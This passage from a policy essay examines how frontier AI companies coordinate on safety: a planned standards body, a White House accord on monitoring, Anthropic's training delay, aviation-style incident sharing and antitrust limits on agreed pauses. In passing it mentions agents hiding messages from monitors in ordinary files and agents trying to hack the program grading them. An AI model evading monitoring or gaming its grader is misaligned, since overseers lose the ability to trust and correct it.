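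The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting accidents and certify auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. Its planners have not decided whether it should run tests itself, since a centre in the US Commerce Department already does some of this testing.

The companies modelled their plan on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But FINRA works under a federal regulator and can fine brokers or bar them from the business. The AI companies have not said what their body could do to a developer that ignored its rules.

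Common tests could protect the public by making it harder for a company to release a model it has barely checked, but they could also protect the companies that write them. Some people in the industry worry that the body will become a barrier to entry and that developers of open models, which anyone can download, will have little say in the standards. 李 reports that Meta and many of these developers are not expected to be assessed at first, but could be later if their models became capable enough. They would then have to meet standards designed by three of their competitors.

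One safeguard would be to set only minimum standards, as the European Commission allowed for car parts, so that a developer could still test its models for longer than required.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain. Each company undertook to set up four layers of control:

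1. It monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure that they do not break into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

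The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, but the accord does not require them to tell each other or the public what the auditors find. If an auditor found that OpenAI's monitoring misses messages that agents hide in ordinary files, Google might never hear about it, even if its own monitoring had the same weakness. The accord starts from the premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

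Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. It leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law later.

The accord also covers a different group of companies from the Forum and the planned standards body:

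| Company | Member of the Forum | Planning the standards body | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| SpaceXAI, Nvidia | No | No | Yes |

SpaceXAI has therefore promised to monitor its models but does not receive the Forum's warnings about what to look for.

### Anthropic's training delay

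In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei put less weight on agreements between companies and more on legislation. He outlined a law with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a generally slower pace at the frontier. A law could bind companies that would never join a voluntary agreement.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No particular incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

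This directly changed Anthropic's schedule, which neither the Forum's agreement nor the accord does for any company. But it did not commit any rival to anything, and six weeks is far less than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for in September. In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down alone reduces risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule would.

Rivals also learned from the announcement when Anthropic expected to start training its next model, which the Forum does not ask members to share. They could use the six weeks to catch up, or delay their own training with less risk of falling behind. Amodei presumably hoped they would delay, but without an agreement Anthropic could not ensure it.

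### Safety research that improves AI itself

Even an agreement that doesn't mention dates can affect speed, because some safety research also helps developers build better models. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, part of an effort to understand how language models work internally so that developers can find and fix safety problems. They studied small components that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. If "Maria Lopez" appears early in a text, for example, the component makes "Lopez" more likely the next time "Maria" appears.

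Later that year, Dan Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used this skill to help design a new kind of model, described in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. They wanted an alternative to the transformer, the standard design for language models, because transformers need much more computation to run on long texts. Existing versions of the alternative did badly at tasks that required recalling earlier words, so the researchers built a new component that could do these tasks. A small model that combined it with two standard layers predicted text slightly better than a transformer of the same size, and hybrid models of this kind could generate text 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

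Better safeguards can also bring a release forward. Amodei said in November that Anthropic would not make new frontier models generally available until its filters against misuse had improved. If another Forum member shared a better way to catch dangerous requests, Anthropic could release its next model sooner. The public would get a safer product, but rivals would feel more pressure to release their own.

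Still, withholding safety research would probably do more harm than good. Engineers who want a faster model have many other sources of ideas, and Fu and colleagues might well have found the same weakness through ordinary testing. People trying to detect deception or block misuse have fewer alternatives. Gan's model partly supports this, because in it faster racing cancels at most about a third of the benefit of better safety research.

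The risk also depends on what companies share. An engineer learns very little about building a more capable model from a list of jailbreaks, but may learn a good deal from an explanation of how a model recalls information. The Forum's narrow categories therefore keep the effect on capabilities small, but they also exclude some of the research that could help safety most.

### Copying the airlines

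In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, Higgins, a professor of aviation, proposes an AI version of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Companies, regulators and academics would pool data and look for hazards before anyone was harmed. Every AI product could have a button for reporting unsafe or invented answers to both the company and the shared body. Higgins partly credits safer flying to anonymous reporting without punishment and to the airlines' early decision not to compete on safety.

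The Frontier Model Forum also points to aviation as a model. It wants governments to require reports only of clearly defined incidents, and companies to share near-misses voluntarily. It warns that companies would share fewer near-misses if sharing one created a legal duty to report it. Airlines' experience supports this warning, although the proposed arrangement would also suit a company that wanted to tell regulators as little as possible.

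Reports are harder to keep anonymous among six companies than among dozens of airlines. A report that an airliner came in too fast at Denver could be about almost any large airline. If a report describes thousands of agents working together on a security test, engineers at the other companies can probably guess whose agents they were, even with the company's name removed.

The Safety Team could also start by ranking the causes of ten years of fatal accidents. AI developers have no comparable list of catastrophes, and they have less need to pool data on everyday faults. If a model gave a dangerous answer once in every 10 million conversations, a company with a billion conversations a day would see about 100 cases a day in its own data. Pooling is more useful against attackers who move from one company's model to the next, and for faults that arise while companies train their largest models,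 since each company trains only a few of those a year.

Those training faults would also be the hardest for companies to discuss. An airline can hand over a record of a bad landing without revealing anything about its fares or future routes. To explain why the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack the program grading them, OpenAI would have to describe how it trains and tests its agents. Rivals could use that description to avoid the same mistake or to improve their own training. An intermediary such as MITRE, which analyses the airlines' data, could keep the raw records and pass on only the lesson, but its analysts would need to know a great deal about every company's methods.

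Amodei and Higgins also disagree about whether companies should compete on safety. Amodei wants them to, so that a company with better practices wins staff and customers and the rest have to match it. Higgins wants AI companies to learn from airlines, which gave up such competition. The airlines' approach makes it less risky to admit a mistake, but it can remove a reason to improve, as car makers' agreement on recycling claims in Britain did. AI developers could get some of both benefits if they agreed never to use shared incident reports in marketing or recruitment but kept competing for good results in tests that outsiders run and publish.

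## Antitrust law and safety agreements among AI developers

An agreement among AI developers never to use incident reports in marketing would limit how they compete, so it could raise antitrust problems. American antitrust law treats some agreements between rivals much more harshly than others, and safety is a weaker justification than most people would expect.

### How the law judges agreements between rivals

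The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn a few kinds outright, whatever their benefits, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports that courts apply the rule of reason in most American antitrust cases.

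Courts do not easily count public safety as a benefit to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", as Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. Congress had decided that competition serves the public, so the engineers could not argue that their field was an exception.

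AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would make much the same argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with them, because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who have never bought anything from these companies. But few company lawyers would want to rely on that. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can all sue, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

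Congress reduced this risk for joint research in the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, after supporters argued that the threat of lawsuits was holding back American technology. It extended the law to joint production in 1993. The law requires courts to judge joint research contracts under the rule of reason. If the partners also notify the Justice Department and the FTC, a successful plaintiff can collect only its actual losses instead of three times that amount.

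Registration does not make a project legal. Partners get no protection for dividing markets, restricting what each of them sells, or exchanging price and sales information that the research doesn't require. The law protects people who are making or carrying out a contract, so it offers little to an engineer who wants to call a rival about a newly discovered flaw with no contract in place.

Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department in advance and ask for a business review letter. The department may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. Even a favourable letter describes only the department's present intentions, and it does not bind states or private plaintiffs. Schnabel and Crane object that the process often takes months, but ProMarket notes that the department expedited several letters during the Covid-19 pandemic,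 when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate on protective equipment.

Until December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These treated joint research as safe from antitrust challenge if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. A project involving all the leading AI developers would have failed that test. The agencies withdrew the guidelines without replacing them, and in February 2026 they asked for public comment on new ones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, was among those that asked for the new guidelines to cover AI safety.

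### From sharing a flaw to delaying training

Suppose Google finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards on several companies' models and sends it to OpenAI. Neither company will charge more or sell less as a result, so a court would very probably apply the rule of reason and approve the exchange. The main danger is that Google might also reveal its commercial plans, such as a release date, by adding that it is holding back its next model until March to fix the flaw.

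A common test before release is riskier, and how risky depends on what the companies agree to do with the results. Felstead thinks the 1984 law probably covers companies that design and try out tests together. But if they also promise not to release a model that fails, they have restricted output. If the test favors the companies that wrote it, a newcomer that fails could accuse them of shutting it out of the market.

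Schnabel and Crane give an example that falls between testing and delay. An executive order asks developers to let the government examine new frontier models for 30 days before release. Several companies might think 90 days would be safer, but each fears falling behind if it alone offers 90. If they all agree to 90, they have also agreed to keep new models off the market for another 60 days, and a court could condemn that outright.

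An agreement to delay training is riskier still. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that developers pause work when tests find a dangerous ability in a model, and that other developers then pause work on similar models. Felstead assesses four versions of this plan:

| Who decides on the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because the companies have agreed nothing |
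| Each company hires the same auditor and promises to pause if any company's model fails | Substantial, though the companies could argue for the rule of reason |
| The companies sign a contract with each other | High, because a court may see a plain restriction on output |
| A law requires the pause | None, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Companies will trust each other to pause only if they have written commitments, inspections and consequences for cheating. All of these make the pause easier to challenge under antitrust law, because they help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

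Anthropic avoided this antitrust problem by delaying training on its own. The plaintiffs suing four AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow down will need evidence that the companies agreed, because courts do not treat it as illegal for rivals merely to watch each other and act alike.

OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would need the other company's consent to assist, so its own decision could turn into an agreement. Felstead thinks that agreement might be an illegal restriction on output.

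### The exemption in the defence bill

On 13 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed an antitrust exemption as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Ten days later they introduced a similar standalone bill, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides sponsored it in the House.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, lists six kinds of risk, including theft of models by hostile countries, help with biological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, and AI that dangerously improves itself. The bill would let companies share information and assistance to reduce these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit anything from training to release, as long as they first told the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict. They would not need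 the department's approval.

Senator Jim Banks's office, in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage and never mentions agreed delays. The bill's delay clause is also broader than the amendment's. The amendment protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate a delay (Congressional Record, 2026), while the later bill protects the agreement itself. An earlier draft from the Law Reform Institute, which Schnabel runs and which advised the sponsors, covered only information and assistance.

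The bill has safeguards. A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and had almost no other purpose. The Justice Department could also ask a judge to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk, perhaps by letting a Chinese developer take the lead.

However, honest companies might struggle to prove their purpose. If the leading developer agrees to a six-month pause, it may also keep its lead for six months, and a plaintiff could argue that this was why it agreed. Companies could therefore still be sued, although the exemption would give them a defence.

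The safeguards are weakest for agreed delays. The bill contains a statement that its protection for sharing information doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing markets or boycotts, but it has no such statement for delays. It also keeps companies' notices to the Justice Department secret, so customers and smaller developers might never learn that their suppliers or rivals had agreed to wait. Latta's own amendment, published by the House Rules Committee, is stricter in one respect, because it would deny the exemption whenever the Attorney General or the FTC determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition.

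It is uncertain whether any version will become law. According to the official record, the Senate ordered the July amendment "to lie on the table", meaning it did not vote on the amendment but left it available for later debate. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. Congress had not finished the defence bill by 17 November, when *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that it was expected in the session after the elections.

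### The argument over a waiver

Amodei argues for antitrust permission because a company achieves little by slowing down alone, and a joint slowdown needs the kind of detailed agreement that courts are most likely to condemn. Even if federal officials promised not to sue, customers and state governments still could.

Three days after Amodei's essay appeared, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. His concern is reasonable, because new rules can burden small companies more than large ones, and an exemption could then let the large ones stop competing with each other.

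Ferguson and Amodei also disagree about whether fast releases are good. Amodei sees their speed as part of the danger. In August, Ferguson called competition between model developers healthy and cited their nearly weekly releases as evidence, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

Others share Ferguson's suspicion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so they could slow down together. "Moat-digging" means protecting a business against newcomers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington offers better leadership. The smog-control case gives critics some support, because the American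 government accused car makers of using joint research as cover for delay. But the companies' motives don't determine whether a slower pace would be safer.

OpenAI sees no need for an antitrust waiver, which fits its description of its talks with Anthropic and Google as about safety, not speed. A few days earlier, Lehane (2026) had called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. If Congress imposed them, companies would not need to agree among themselves to follow the same rules. OpenAI's position would be weaker if the talks turned to dates or if Congress did nothing.

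The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the release of new AI capabilities deserves special protection. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from antitrust agencies. Several recommended business review letters. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that harmed competition. Another thought AI developers had already shown they lack the right incentives, and preferred regulation.

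One of the experts who favoured guidance doubted, citing the *Professional Engineers* ruling, that agencies may offset harm to competition with benefits unrelated to competition. This is the main weakness of guidance, because agencies can say how they would apply the rule of reason but can't change what courts weigh under it. Guidance therefore works well for shared warnings and jointly designed tests but poorly for an agreed pause.

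In a November 2025 paper, Felstead proposes that the agencies issue guidelines covering AI safety and that Congress exempt good-faith sharing of information about the risks. For pauses, he would amend the joint research law to allow restrictions with a narrow safety trigger, a time limit and a review process. He also mentions the Defense Production Act, under which the president can approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, giving the companies a defence against antitrust claims. Using the Act would require no new law, but the president would have to want the companies to slow down.

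I think the critics are right that developers don't need a broad antitrust exemption to warn each other about dangers, but Amodei is right that they can't agree to slow down without legal risk under current law. A law that required a pause would be better than one that permitted it, because it would bind companies that refused to join and let Congress set the terms instead of the leading developers.

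### Has legal fear stopped any sharing?

The best evidence that antitrust law has made AI developers more cautious about cooperating comes from Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, who knows what its members discuss. He told Congress that antitrust law had made members take "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to detect distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all.

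Cooperation against distillation is an unusual kind of safety sharing because companies might jointly refuse certain customers or limit early access to new models, either of which could keep competitors out. Lawyers have good reason to be careful about that, but their caution is weak evidence of how they would treat a report of a jailbreak.

The other evidence is less direct. Schnabel and Crane write that in off-the-record meetings, employees of leading developers often blame their own companies' lawyers for the lack of cooperation. They also point to cybersecurity, where the Justice Department and the FTC found in 2014 that some companies hesitated to share information about threats because lawyers had warned them about antitrust. The agencies announced that the law should not be an obstacle, and Congress passed an exemption for such sharing the following year. Schnabel and Crane concede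 that the exemption may have done little to change what the law allowed, but they credit it with making the law much clearer.

Companies have still shared a good deal through the Forum and by testing each other's models, although the Forum's legal terms took about a year to settle. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Fear of antitrust liability has probably made sharing slower and narrower, but none of these accounts describes a company keeping a dangerous flaw from its rivals on legal advice.

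Rivalry could explain much of the remaining silence. Schnabel and Crane accept that competitive pressure and personal feuds may limit cooperation too, and a company that would rather keep its findings private can cite legal risk instead. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the Senate bill, expects that companies will "lose the excuse for staying silent" once they have legal protection.

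Developers could test this without waiting for Congress by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter. None appeared to have done so when Felstead wrote his 2025 paper. He suggests they may fear that the department would decline to answer, leaving them with more uncertainty and perhaps an investigation. That risk is serious for a plan to pause training, but much less so for a plan to share jailbreaks.
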